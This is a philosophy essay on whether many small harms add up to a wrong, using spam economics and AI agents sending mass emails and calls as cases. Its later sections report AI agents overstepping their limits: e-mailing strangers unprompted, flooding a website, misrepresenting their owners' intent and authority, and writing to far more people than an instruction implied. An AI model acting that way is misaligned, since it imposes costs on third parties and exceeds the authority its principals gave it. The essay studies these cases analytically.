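- Small risks of death to many people can together outweigh a large risk of death to one.
- No number of probable headaches can outweigh a high risk of death to one person.
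- Enough probable headaches can outweigh a low risk of death to one person.
- This can remain true when we repeat the choice so often that someone will almost certainly die.

Lazar shows why limited aggregation cannot be extended to risk simply by averaging the values it assigns to possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a doctor can either treat Xavier or prevent headaches for a billion people. There is a 99 per cent chance that Xavier has an illness that will kill him without treatment, and a 10 per cent chance that the billion people will all get headaches. The headaches count for nothing if Xavier is ill, but they count in full if he is not.

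Suppose saving Xavier's life is worth a million and preventing a headache is worth one. Treating him then has an expected value of 990,000. The headaches count only if Xavier is well and the others are ill, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent, but with a billion headaches at stake, the expected value of preventing them is a million. The doctor should therefore leave Xavier untreated. With enough headaches, the same would be true no matter how likely he was to die.

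Lazar's own principle combines the two measures. It weighs the risk a person faces beforehand against the total harm that other people can expect to suffer, provided that those harms are large enough to be relevant. If she would be required to bear that risk herself to prevent those harms, she has no claim to protection from it.

A person who faces a 90 per cent risk of death has a claim, because nobody has to accept such a risk to prevent headaches, however many there are. The headache sufferers have no claim, because everyone must put up with a headache to prevent nine-tenths of an expected death. If the risk of death is only one in 10,000, Lazar thinks that a person would have to bear it to prevent nine million expected headaches. That person then has no claim, and the doctor may prevent the headaches.

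Under this test, a group's combined interests can defeat a person's claim, so it departs from the individualist restriction, which lets each person object only on her own behalf. Lazar accepts this because he is not a contractualist. His first version of the principle had a worse problem. If someone need not bear a 50 per cent risk of death to prevent 99 expected deaths, that version would have required a rescuer to protect that person rather than prevent the 99 expected deaths. In his final version, a claim gives way as soon as the relevant harms on the other side outweigh it. In Steuwer's cases, this version would let Bob lose his leg whether a Californian would otherwise die from the dust or from the wheel, since one expected death is worse than a lost leg.

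If people's claims depend on the risk each of them faces, headaches can outweigh a death when nobody knows who will die. Suppose that preventing a great many headaches will kill exactly one person out of a billion. Each of the billion runs only a tiny risk, so none of them has a claim, and we may do whatever has the greatest expected benefit. With enough headaches, that means preventing them even though someone will die, whereas we would have to save that person if we knew who it was.

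Lazar defends this result by comparing claims with duties of rescue, which also depend on what we know. He could probably prevent a murder in Brazil by telephoning the right person, but he has no duty to, because he doesn't know whom to call. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because his ignorance about Brazil prevents him from helping, whereas we could save the unknown person by leaving the headaches alone. Lazar advises anyone who cannot accept the result to use an ex post version of limited aggregation instead, and to explain why we may run small risks repeatedly when imposing the same total risk in one act would be wrong.

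### When convenience may cost a life

Some of these views would let the woman go ahead for much less than $10,000. The table compares her original scheme with two variants. In one, she imposes the same risk on the million strangers to save herself $10 worth of trouble. In the other, a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk themselves to save $10 worth of trouble, like drivers going to the pharmacy. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases. The table assumes random, independent risks, a multiplier of 4 and the 10,000-to-one rule for limited aggregation.

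| View | She gains $10,000, strangers bear the risk | She saves $10, strangers bear the risk | A million people each save $10 and bear the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-cost limit | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Largest-cost limit, ex ante | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Largest-cost limit, ex post | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
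| Limited aggregation, ex post | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lazar's final principle | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |

Only the ex ante version of the largest-cost limit permits an agent to impose an expected death on other people for her own convenience. Saving $10 is worth more to her than avoiding a $5 risk is to any stranger, so she may impose the risk on any number of them. The total-cost limit would permit the expected death only with a multiplier of at least 499,999.

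Limited aggregation is less secure than the table suggests. If a cost counted only against a gain up to a thousand times its size, the $5 risks would be too small to count against $10,000, and the ex ante version would let her go ahead. The risks would still count against a gain of $10, so she could risk the strangers' lives for $10,000 but not for $10.

The ex post views have the opposite difficulty. They forbid a million people to run a risk that each has good reason to accept, because one of them will probably die. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to avoid this by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. The dead driver's complaint would then include his death, but we would also consider how small his risk was. The woman could make the same point about each of her victims, so such a view must also give weight to the fact that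 the driver took his risk for his own benefit, while she endangered strangers for hers.

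## Bulk e-mail: one sender's profit and everyone's lost seconds

Spam is a real practice with much the same structure as the basic case. A sender e-mails millions of strangers, a few of them buy something, and the rest lose the few seconds it takes to delete the message. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants behind them took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people lost about $100 for every dollar that the spammers and merchants received. An earlier version of the paper (Reiley and Rao 2012) estimated that this ratio was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

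### How the estimate works

About $6.5 billion of the cost was for spam filters, extra servers and the staff who ran them. The rest, just under $14 billion, was for recipients' time. The British campaign site Stop Junk Mail (2012) reconstructed that part of the calculation:

1. Spammers send about 90 billion messages a day. Filters stop all but 1.2 per cent, which leaves 1.08 billion in people's inboxes.
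2. Deleting a message takes five seconds, so deleting a year's worth takes 547.5 million hours.
3. At an average American wage of $25 an hour, that time is worth about $13.7 billion.

Each step is open to question. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), asked around and concluded that deleting a message takes closer to one second, which reduces the cost of people's time to $2.8 billion and the ratio to about 46. Stop Junk Mail objects that the calculation treats all the world's spam as if Americans received it. That overstates the American cost, although it makes the comparison with worldwide revenue fairer. However, a 2004 survey of 1,000 American adults, described in the law firm Miller Canfield's *Survey Finds That $21.6 Billion Worth of Time is Spent Deleting Spam*, implied about twice as many lost hours. The estimate would have to be a hundred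 times too high for spam to cost others no more than it earned, and none of these corrections is nearly that large.

These figures are old, but spam is still common. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, found that 45 per cent of the world's e-mail traffic in 2025 was spam. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) reports that in 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated that scam phone calls cost Americans $3 billion in nuisance and wasted time and another $10.5 billion in money lost to fraud.

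### One campaign under three limits

The revenue figures come from computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' networks. In 2008, one team spent 26 days inside a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) reports that 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy led to 28 sales, worth $2,731.88. The same paper gives a price of $100 to $500 for sending a million messages. At that price the campaign would have cost at least $35,000, so only someone who already controlled the botnet could have made a profit. We can therefore treat $2,732 as the sender's maximum gain.

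Nobody knows how many of the messages reached an inbox. If we use Rao and Reiley's figure of 1.2 per cent and assume that each message went to a different person, 4.2 million people lost five seconds each, a total of 5,833 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. At $25 an hour, each recipient lost about 3.5 cents and together they lost about $146,000, 53 times the sender's revenue. This leaves out the cost of filters, because one more campaign probably adds little to it. The 28 buyers may also have gained something, but even if each valued the goods at twice the price, the losses would be about 27 times the combined gains of the sender and buyers.

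If the total cost sets the limit, the campaign is permissible only if Scheffler's multiplier is at least 52. With a multiplier of 4, the sender may reach about 393,000 inboxes, less than a tenth of the actual number. Even if deleting a message takes one second instead of five, the multiplier has to be almost 10. If the largest individual cost sets the limit, the sender may go ahead, because $2,732 is worth far more to him than five seconds are to anyone else.

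Under limited aggregation, the verdict depends on how much the sender has at stake. Suppose again that a loss counts against gains up to 10,000 times its size. A loss of five seconds then counts against any gain up to $347. The whole campaign made more than that, so the recipients' losses are irrelevant to it. They would have counted if he had sent a tenth as many messages and made $273.

A spammer can make his campaign any size, since he can remove any address from his list without affecting the rest. The table also shows the verdicts on a single message. On average, the sender earned less than a tenth of a cent for each message that reached an inbox.

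| What we judge | Sender's gain | Recipients' total loss | Total-cost limit (multiplier of 4) | Largest-cost limit | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | $2,732 | $146,000 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| A tenth of it | $273 | $14,600 | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| One message in one inbox | 0.07 cents | 3.5 cents | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Sending a single message is wrong on all three views, because the recipient loses about 50 times what the sender can expect to gain from it. Hart's test treats acts as separate choices if a person could drop them one by one, so on that test the campaign should be judged message by message. Each recipient can then object that the sender would have lost almost nothing by leaving him off the list, without mentioning anyone else's loss.

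A contractualist who judges rules instead of acts can't easily use this argument. A rule against writing to people who will probably lose more than the sender gains would cost the sender his whole $2,732, and no single recipient loses that much. The argument also fails if the scheme is indivisible, as we can stipulate for the basic case. Still, the argument shows that someone who accepts the largest-cost limit need not approve of ordinary spam.

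### Changing the sender and the message

Hardly anyone defends spam. Its total cost is one possible reason, but there are others. Spammers deceive people, they write to people without their consent, their messages pile up in every inbox, and most of them only want to make some money. We can find out how much each of these matters by changing one at a time in an imagined case.

If the pharmacy sold real medicine, gave its true name and sent the messages from its own computers, the recipients would still lose 5,833 hours. I think most people would still object, though less strongly. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat non-deceptive commercial spam as advertising that some people want. Gans asks whether much other advertising would also count as imposing a cost on the public, but notes that spam costs others far more for each dollar it earns.

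Deception matters most because it turns small costs into large ones. The FCC reported in 2025 that the median victim of phone fraud loses $1,480. A fraudster who makes $1,000 from such a victim has exceeded the largest-cost limit, so the limit rules out the fraud without adding up the losses of other victims. The honest sender is a harder case for the limit because each recipient loses only seconds.

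Suppose that 4.2 million people subscribe to a newsletter and delete this week's issue without reading it. They lose as much time as the spammer's victims, but the publisher has done nothing wrong. Their agreement can't matter only as evidence that they expect to gain overall, as an aggregationist might say, because someone who signs up for a newsletter that turns out to be dull has no complaint against the publisher, even if every issue wastes his time.

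However, a message isn't wrong just because its recipients didn't agree to receive it. The authorities may send a flood warning to every phone in a city without asking first, and a stranger may write to a scientist with a question about her work. Gans describes e-mail as an open system in which strangers can write to us, and suggests that the billions spent on dealing with spam are the price of keeping it open. If that is right, people with e-mail addresses have accepted that strangers may write to them, but not that anyone may write to all of them at once on the slight chance of a sale.

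*Towards an Effective Organization-Wide Bulk Email System* (2023) gives the example of a university's chief information officer who e-mails 20,000 employees to tell them that voicemail will be down between five and seven on Sunday morning. If reading the message and getting back to work takes two minutes, at 75 cents a minute, the notice costs $30,000. That is $1.50 per employee, more than 40 times what the spam cost each recipient, and perhaps only 3 per cent of them find the notice useful. People would call this wasteful but not wicked. The university pays for its employees' time, so the cost falls mainly on the officer's own employer.

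Stop Junk Mail estimates that the average American internet user received 4.4 spam messages a day and spent 22 seconds deleting them, at a cost of 15 cents. Over a year that is more than two hours, or about $56. If the pharmacy's message had been the only spam ever sent, each recipient would have lost five seconds in a lifetime. Many people would find that much less objectionable, so the accumulation of spam in each inbox explains some of our hostility.

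But adding up each person's losses over a lifetime does not easily make the largest-cost limit rule out spam. Fifty years of spam at $56 a year costs a person $2,800, whereas the botnet's operators might have made $3.5 million in a single year if the 26 days were typical. Pairwise comparison therefore favours the biggest spammers, because a ban would cost them far more than a rule permitting spam would cost each recipient.

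The burden on each person is so small mainly because of filters. Rao and Reiley estimated that without them, people would receive 100 times as much spam. At five seconds a message, that is about 37 minutes a day, and they doubted that e-mail would have remained popular. A recipient with no filter could object that he had lost a useful way to communicate, which is a much stronger complaint than having lost 22 seconds.

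Stop Junk Mail denies that even the 22 seconds have a cost. It calls the calculation as daft as working out what blowing one's nose costs the economy, because people would not have spent those seconds earning money anyway. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the economy loses $14 billion in output, but it does not show that the time is worth nothing. People value their free time too, and if five seconds were worth nothing, 37 minutes made up of five-second losses would be worth nothing either.

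Suppose the sender has no other way to get $2,732 for an operation. Most of us would judge her less harshly. The largest-cost limit cannot explain this, because it already permits her to send the messages to pay for a holiday. The total-cost limit can explain it if the multiplier rises with the stakes. The campaign imposes losses of $146,000 if deleting a message takes five seconds, and $29,000 if it takes one. With a multiplier of 3 for a holiday, she may impose about $10,900, so the campaign is wrong in either case. With a multiplier of 25 for the operation, she may impose about $71,000, so the campaign is permissible if deletion takes one second but still wrong if it takes five.

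The multiplier she needs depends on her having no other way to get the money. Gans remarks on how much talent the spam industry has, and a programmer who could make $2,500 from honest work in the same time would need a multiplier of about 628.

Someone who e-mails one stranger, once, to advertise real medicine is at worst a nuisance. As with Jones and the gambler, the complaint each person would have on his own does not explain why it is seriously wrong to do the same to 4.2 million people. The total cost is the most natural explanation, even if the recipients could remove the objection by agreeing to bear that cost.

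### How the law combines small losses

No recipient would go to court over 3.5 cents, so a sender who causes only tiny losses could ignore the law if victims could sue only for what they lost. The law can instead set a fixed sum for each message or call. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed FCC rule would eliminate the right to tell robocallers to stop*, courts can make a business pay up to $1,500 for each illegal automated call it makes after someone asks it to stop. At $25 an hour, a call that wastes a minute costs the person who answers it 42 cents, so the maximum is 3,600 times the loss. It may then be worthwhile for one person to sue, and a business that makes 10,000 such calls risks having to pay $15 million, however little it earned from them.

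The FCC counts violations by phone companies in the same way. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes a base penalty of $2,500 for each call that a company carries without properly checking the company that passed it on, and $1,000 for each call whose caller ID it wrongly vouches for.

The other device is the class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. None of the strangers in the basic case would pay a lawyer to recover ten cents, but one of them could sue for all of them and recover $100,000. This is compatible with the individualist restriction because a class action combines claims that people already have. If no stranger had a valid claim to his own ten cents, a million strangers together would have nothing to recover. Class actions therefore help people enforce their claims, but they don't show whether the total makes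 the act wrong.

American law also requires prior consent for some kinds of message but not others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, automated calls and texts to mobile phones are generally illegal unless the recipient has agreed in writing beforehand. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which covers commercial e-mail, lets a business write to people who have not agreed, as long as it identifies itself honestly and stops when they ask. A right to opt out suits a recipient who complains that the sender could have left him off the list at almost no cost. The National Consumer Law Center objects to an FCC proposal to repeal the requirement that businesses stop automated calls when people ask them to.

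Economists have proposed charging for each message instead. Stop Junk Mail describes one such scheme, in which the sender pays the recipient a small sum for opening a message unless the recipient waives it. If every recipient of the pharmacy's message had collected 3.5 cents, the sender would have owed $146,000, and he would not have sent it. Such a charge makes senders bear the total cost, which discourages them from e-mailing people who are unlikely to buy, much as postage does with paper advertisements. According to Stop Junk Mail, a sender needs a response rate of roughly 2 per cent to break even on paper advertisements, but as little as 0.0001 per cent on spam.

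Rao and Reiley were lukewarm about such charges. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the managing editor of the journal that published their article, explains that no system linked e-mail to payments and that spammers could have hijacked other people's accounts to send themselves thousands of paid messages. Rao and Reiley preferred to put pressure on the few banks that process spammers' sales.

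## An AI agent that imposes small costs on millions for one person

In late summer 2026, journalists, academics and lawyers began to get emails from senders who introduced themselves as AI agents and offered to work for a small fee. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as finding someone's email address and writing to it. These agents ran on iLands, a platform where anyone can set up an agent and leave it to earn money online. Their offers included fact-checking an article for $20 and explaining what an AI agent is (Koebler 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

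Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, told Koebler that he had received about forty of these e-mails in a week. In *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, reported more than a dozen in three days. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026), Tangermann reported about as many at the website Futurism over six weeks.

A screenshot that Smith (2026) posted on social media shows the founder's figures. More than 27,000 agents ran on the platform, and each used about 23 cents of computing a day, or roughly $6,200 a day in total. If each agent sent one e-mail a day and each e-mail took its recipient half a minute, strangers lost 225 hours a day. At the $25 an hour used for spam, that time was worth about $5,600, nearly as much as the agents cost to run.

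The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo. He said nobody had told the agents to send the e-mails, but that "the burden on recipients is just as real". iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was reviewing limits on how often agents may write and how many may write to the same person.

In a much smaller incident on Christmas Day 2025, the operators of AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage, told a group of agents to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs how one agent found the address of Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, and sent him a thank-you note. Pike was furious. The agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", according to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. AI Village's co-creator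 Adam Binksmith replied to Willison that the time wasted was probably "pretty minimal", but that the team had told the agents to stop.

Binksmith was probably right about the time. Three hundred e-mails that take a minute each take up five hours of strangers' time in total. But Pike complained that a machine had thanked him at all. He could have said the same if he had been the only recipient, so a complaint like his doesn't depend on adding anything up.

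### One man's question to 3,000 pubs

Neither incident has a single principal, meaning a person on whose behalf an agent acts. A cleaner case comes from Ireland, where Matt Cortland's voice agent, Rachel, rang more than 3,000 pubs over the St Patrick's Day weekend in 2026 to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. According to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026), 2,052 pubs answered and over 1,000 gave a price. Cortland spent about €200 ($230) and a lot of his own time on the calls, and used the answers to build a public price index.

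If each answered call took a minute, the pubs lost 34 hours in total, worth about $855, or about 42 cents per pub. Most staff did not realise they were talking to a machine. A publican who found out afterwards called it "a good laugh", but Cortland still apologised.

Since the index is public, it may save drinkers more than the calls cost the pubs, in which case Cortland needs no permission to favour himself. But suppose he had wanted only cheaper beer for himself. He had paid €7.80 for a pint in Dublin, and the index average was €5.95, so knowing where to go might save him about $2.12 a pint. The largest-cost limit would permit the calls once he had saved 42 cents more than his expenses, which takes about 110 pints. With Scheffler's multiplier at 4, he would need to save $171 more than his expenses, which takes about 190 pints.

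A person phoning by hand would need fifty hours to make 3,000 one-minute calls, and hardly anyone would do that for a cheaper pint. *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cortland hopes to repeat the exercise for American prescription drugs and perhaps for pizza in New York.

### A million enquiries for $10,000

The basic case needs a larger gain and many more strangers. Suppose the woman wants to sell her late father's model railway. A dealer has made her an offer, but she thinks some collector would pay $10,000 more, so she tells her agent to find him. It sends individually worded e-mails to a million people. The collector buys the railway for exactly what it is worth to him. Everyone else spends about fourteen seconds working out that the message is of no use to them, which costs them ten cents each. After paying for the computing, the woman is $10,000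 better off than if she had sold to the dealer.

The numbers are the same as in the basic case, so the verdicts are the same. The agent matters because it makes such numbers possible for an ordinary person with no botnet. At two minutes a letter, writing to a million people herself would have taken her about seventeen years of full-time work.

Her effort used to protect the strangers as well. Writing a letter usually takes longer than reading one, and a person who writes by hand stops when another letter isn't worth her trouble. So even a selfish writer rarely took up time that was worth more to her readers than the letters were to her. Now suppose that an agent can write an e-mail for a tenth of a cent and that each new reader loses ten cents. A selfish principal lets the agent continue until the chance of another sale is worth less than a tenth of a cent. At that point strangers lose a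 hundred dollars for every dollar she can expect to gain, which is roughly the ratio Rao and Reiley estimated for spam.

Willison thinks the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with a human, because it calls for human judgment. His rule would also bring back some of the effort that the agent removes. If the woman had to approve each recipient and took five seconds each time, a million approvals would take her nearly 1,400 hours. Each approval would take about 3.5 cents' worth of her time, so she would have no reason to send a message whose cost to the recipient was more than about three times what she expected to gain from it. This works only if she looks at each name, and most people would soon want to approve them all at once.

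An agent can also be more considerate than a bulk mailer, because it can easily find out who is likely to be interested. The man behind the database program DB Pro describes two iLands agents that found him on a discussion forum and wrote to him, at least one of them after reading up on his product and its competitors. Suppose the woman's agent ranks the million people by their interest in model railways, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the collector is among the first 10,000. Writing only to those people brings her $9,000 on average and costs them $1,000, so she needs no special permission. Writing to the other 990,000 brings her another $1,000 on average and costs them $99,000. Scheffler's formula compares her plan with every better option, so she may write to the rest as well only if M is at least 98.

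None of this affects the largest-cost limit if we judge the plan as a whole, because her $1,000 gain still outweighs anyone's ten-cent cost. If we judge each message separately, the limit forbids nearly all the later ones, because each is worth only about a tenth of a cent to her. An agent that can rank the list therefore weakens spammers' defence that nobody could tell in advance which recipients would want the message.

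### Who acted, and how many times

When the woman instructs her agent, it is fairly clear whose act it is, but this is much less clear on iLands. People set up the agents there, but Tang says nobody directed the e-mails. Koebler notes that creators could in theory make money, whereas Tedium says the agents are earning only to pay for their own computing. One agent told Tangermann it had sold nothing in 26 days.

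Sometimes a public search doesn't reveal who is behind an e-mail. favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, tried to find out who was behind "Leo Ashford", the name on one of the e-mails to Smith, and found nothing public that linked it to a person or an account. favour_ilands is itself an iLands agent, so it is hardly neutral, but anyone can repeat the search.

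This uncertainty takes away the best defence of the people behind the agents, because someone with nothing at stake, like Parfit's bystander, has no permission to favour themselves. If the creator gains nothing from an e-mail, a multiplier makes no difference, and even the largest-cost limit forbids the message because the recipient loses a few seconds. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to count the agent's own interest in continuing to run, and Sebo studies whether agents have any such interest. If instead the platform gains, we should compare the company's gain with the losses from all 27,000 agents' e-mails together.

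The number of acts is unclear too. The woman typed a one-sentence instruction, which her agent might carry out in a thousand runs of a thousand e-mails. Each run would be worth $10 to her on average and cost strangers $100 in total. Limited aggregation forbids each run but permits all thousand together, as it does with any scheme that she can describe as either one act or a thousand. She might argue that typing the instruction was her only choice.

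That argument is weak because she could have set a limit. Nylas, a company that provides e-mail accounts for agents, lets customers cap the number of messages an account may send each day, according to its documentation. Without a cap, the account can send as many as the customer's billing plan allows. The principal can therefore choose the number, one recipient at a time, so the messages are separate under Hart's test for counting choices, even if she leaves the number to the agent.

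Caps of this kind apply to each account, so with a thousand accounts and a cap of a thousand messages a day, she would reach a million people in a day without breaking any limit. Someone who thinks the total matters has to add up the costs that all her accounts impose, while someone who considers only the largest individual cost can ignore the number of accounts unless several of them write to the same person.

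The measures iLands is considering differ in the same way. Preventing several agents from writing to one person would have protected Sebo, but the total would stay the same if the agents wrote to other people instead. A limit on each agent's messages reduces the total, as long as nobody responds by creating more agents.

### A billion principals

So far only one person has used an agent like this. Suppose a billion people do, and each agent contacts 1,000 strangers. That makes a trillion contacts among eight billion people, or 125 each. At fourteen seconds a contact, everyone loses about half an hour.

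| Who uses an agent | Contacts per stranger reached | Loss to each stranger reached | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principal, 1,000 strangers | 1 | $0.10 | $100 |
| One principal, a million strangers | 1 | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| One principal, everyone alive | 1 | $0.10 | $800 million |
| A billion principals, 1,000 strangers each | 125 | $12.50 | $100 billion |
| The same every day for a year | 45,625 | About $4,560 | $36.5 trillion |

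Each person's losses now add up, so a contractualist can object to the practice. A bystander who has no agent loses $12.50. A principal loses the same amount, so if her thousand messages bring her $20, she is only $7.50 better off. The bystander has the stronger complaint and can reject the rule that permits the practice, as he can whenever the messages bring each principal less than $25.

Scheffler's formula applies to each principal's own act, which costs strangers $100 in total. With M at 4, she needs to gain at least $20. When a billion people have agents, the largest-cost limit is similar, at $25. When only one person has an agent, the largest-cost limit lets her write to 1,000 people for any gain above ten cents, while the formula still requires $20.

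In practice, the messages would be spread less evenly. Agents write to people with public addresses whose work seems to fit the message, which is why Sebo heard from so many. If the trillion messages went to 1 per cent of the world's population, those 80 million people would each receive 12,500. Reading them would take each person fifty hours, at a cost of $1,250. Few principals would gain that much from a thousand e-mails, so the largest-cost limit would rule out the practice almost entirely.

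In an extreme case, the whole cost falls on one party. Jamaica Observer's *Thousands of OpenAI AI agents went rogue, took over German website* (2026), an AFP report, describes agents that left about 18,000 messages on one website for programmers. The people who run the site could complain about this without relying on a theory of aggregation.

None of this applies to the woman if she is the only one with an agent, because judging a rule by what would happen if it were generally accepted does not limit anyone with a rare power. But an agent that costs a few hundred dollars to run will not stay rare for long. If she is protected because few others do the same, she loses that protection once everyone can afford an agent.

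### Tracing agents and the law of agency

Recent work on agents' effects on third parties mostly deals with one harmful contact at a time. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, want to link an agent's behaviour to the account that deployed it. They point out that the evidence is split. The victim sees the message but not the account behind it, while the company that hosts the model sees the account but not what the agent does in the outside world. Their method connects the two:

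1. A victim reports an agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for instance an unusual reference code in a reply.
3. The company that hosts the model searches its records for that signal within a short period.
4. A match identifies the session and the account.

An operator who wants to hide can remove the code by having another program rewrite everything before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that depend on meaning, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. The agent needs this information to do its job, so removing it makes the agent less useful.

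The method traces one message to the account behind it but does not add up what that account has cost everyone. That is enough for a serious fraud, where one victim's loss justifies the search. But reporting the woman would take each recipient much longer than fourteen seconds, so probably nobody would do it. If someone did, the authority would learn that she had cost him ten cents. Under the largest-cost limit, that is all it needs to know, and there is no case against her. Under the total-cost limit, it would still have to find the other 999,999 messages, possibly spread over many accounts and several companies. Tracing does make it possible to add up the losses, because only the account links them.

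*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) considers AI agents in light of the law governing people who act for others. A human agent has the authority his principal gives him, including authority to do what he reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. He must be loyal, acting only for the principal's benefit, and the law encourages him to tell the people he deals with who his principal is. If he spends $150 when he was allowed $100, he may have to pay the difference himself. Software can't pay damages or go to prison, so the threat of personal liability can't keep AI agents within their authority in the same way.

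Their examples are mostly purchases, in which an agent deals with one seller and the question is whether it served its principal well. They do worry that bad people will use AI agents to carry out harmful plans "at greater speed and scale". But the woman is not a bad person with a harmful plan, and no single e-mail of hers does much harm. Law built around one principal, one agent and one third party does not obviously cover a million third parties who have each lost ten cents.

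Two other works come closer to the problem. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents with e-mail accounts, reports eleven cases, including uncontrolled use of resources, and finds that agents misrepresented proportionality as well as their owners' intent and authority. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a formula for the expected harm of an autonomous action. Economists normally calculate expected harm by adding up the harm to everyone affected. This is the aggregationist's method, so a reader who thinks only the largest individual loss matters would have to reject it before using the formula.

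### Does the permission cover what the agent does?

The simplest argument that the permission extends to her agent is that delegation makes no moral difference. If the woman may write to a million people herself, she may have her agent do it, since each of them loses the same fourteen seconds either way. Her readers would not benefit if she spent seventeen years writing the e-mails herself. It would also be unfair to let a person with secretaries write thousands of letters while forbidding a person with software to do so. On this view, any objection to the agent's sending a million e-mails applies equally to her sending them herself.

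That seems right about a single campaign, but a person can use her permission many times. With a multiplier of 4, she may cost others up to $5 for every dollar she gains, and the formula doesn't limit how much she may gain this way. She made few such choices when each one took effort, but an agent can look for them all day. If it earns her $10,000 a year at the worst permitted rate, it costs other people $50,000 a year, and if everyone's agent does the same, everyone gains $10,000 and loses $50,000. Someone who found a multiplier of 4 reasonable probably didn't imagine people using it thousands of times. The defender of a total-cost limit may need a lower multiplier for an agent's routine choices, or a limit on the total over a year.

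Another objection is that the agent never asked the woman whether she wanted to use her permission to favour herself, and used it to the full. As Scheffler insists, a person may decline to use such a permission, and many people would decline here. If the agent had asked whether she wanted to cost strangers $100,000 in order to sell a model railway for $10,000 more, she might well have said no.

Under the law's idea of implied authority, "Find me a buyer" plainly allows the agent to write to some collectors. It is hard to believe that a human agent would reasonably take it to cover a million strangers, if only because he would expect his client to be embarrassed. The instruction to do random acts of kindness was even vaguer, and the operators of AI Village stopped the e-mails once they saw how people reacted. Even so, a principal who leaves the number of e-mails open and takes the money can't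 disown them afterwards. Because she gains from them, she is responsible for their total cost.

She could still answer that the strangers need not lose anything, because their own agents can read her messages for them. One of Cortland's calls reached a hotel's automated phone system, and the two machines failed to understand each other but wasted no one's time. If software reads and discards an e-mail for a tenth of a cent, a million e-mails cost their recipients $1,000, and she needs no permission. But if only half the recipients have such software, the other half still lose $50,000, and her multiplier of 4 is not quite enough to cover the total.
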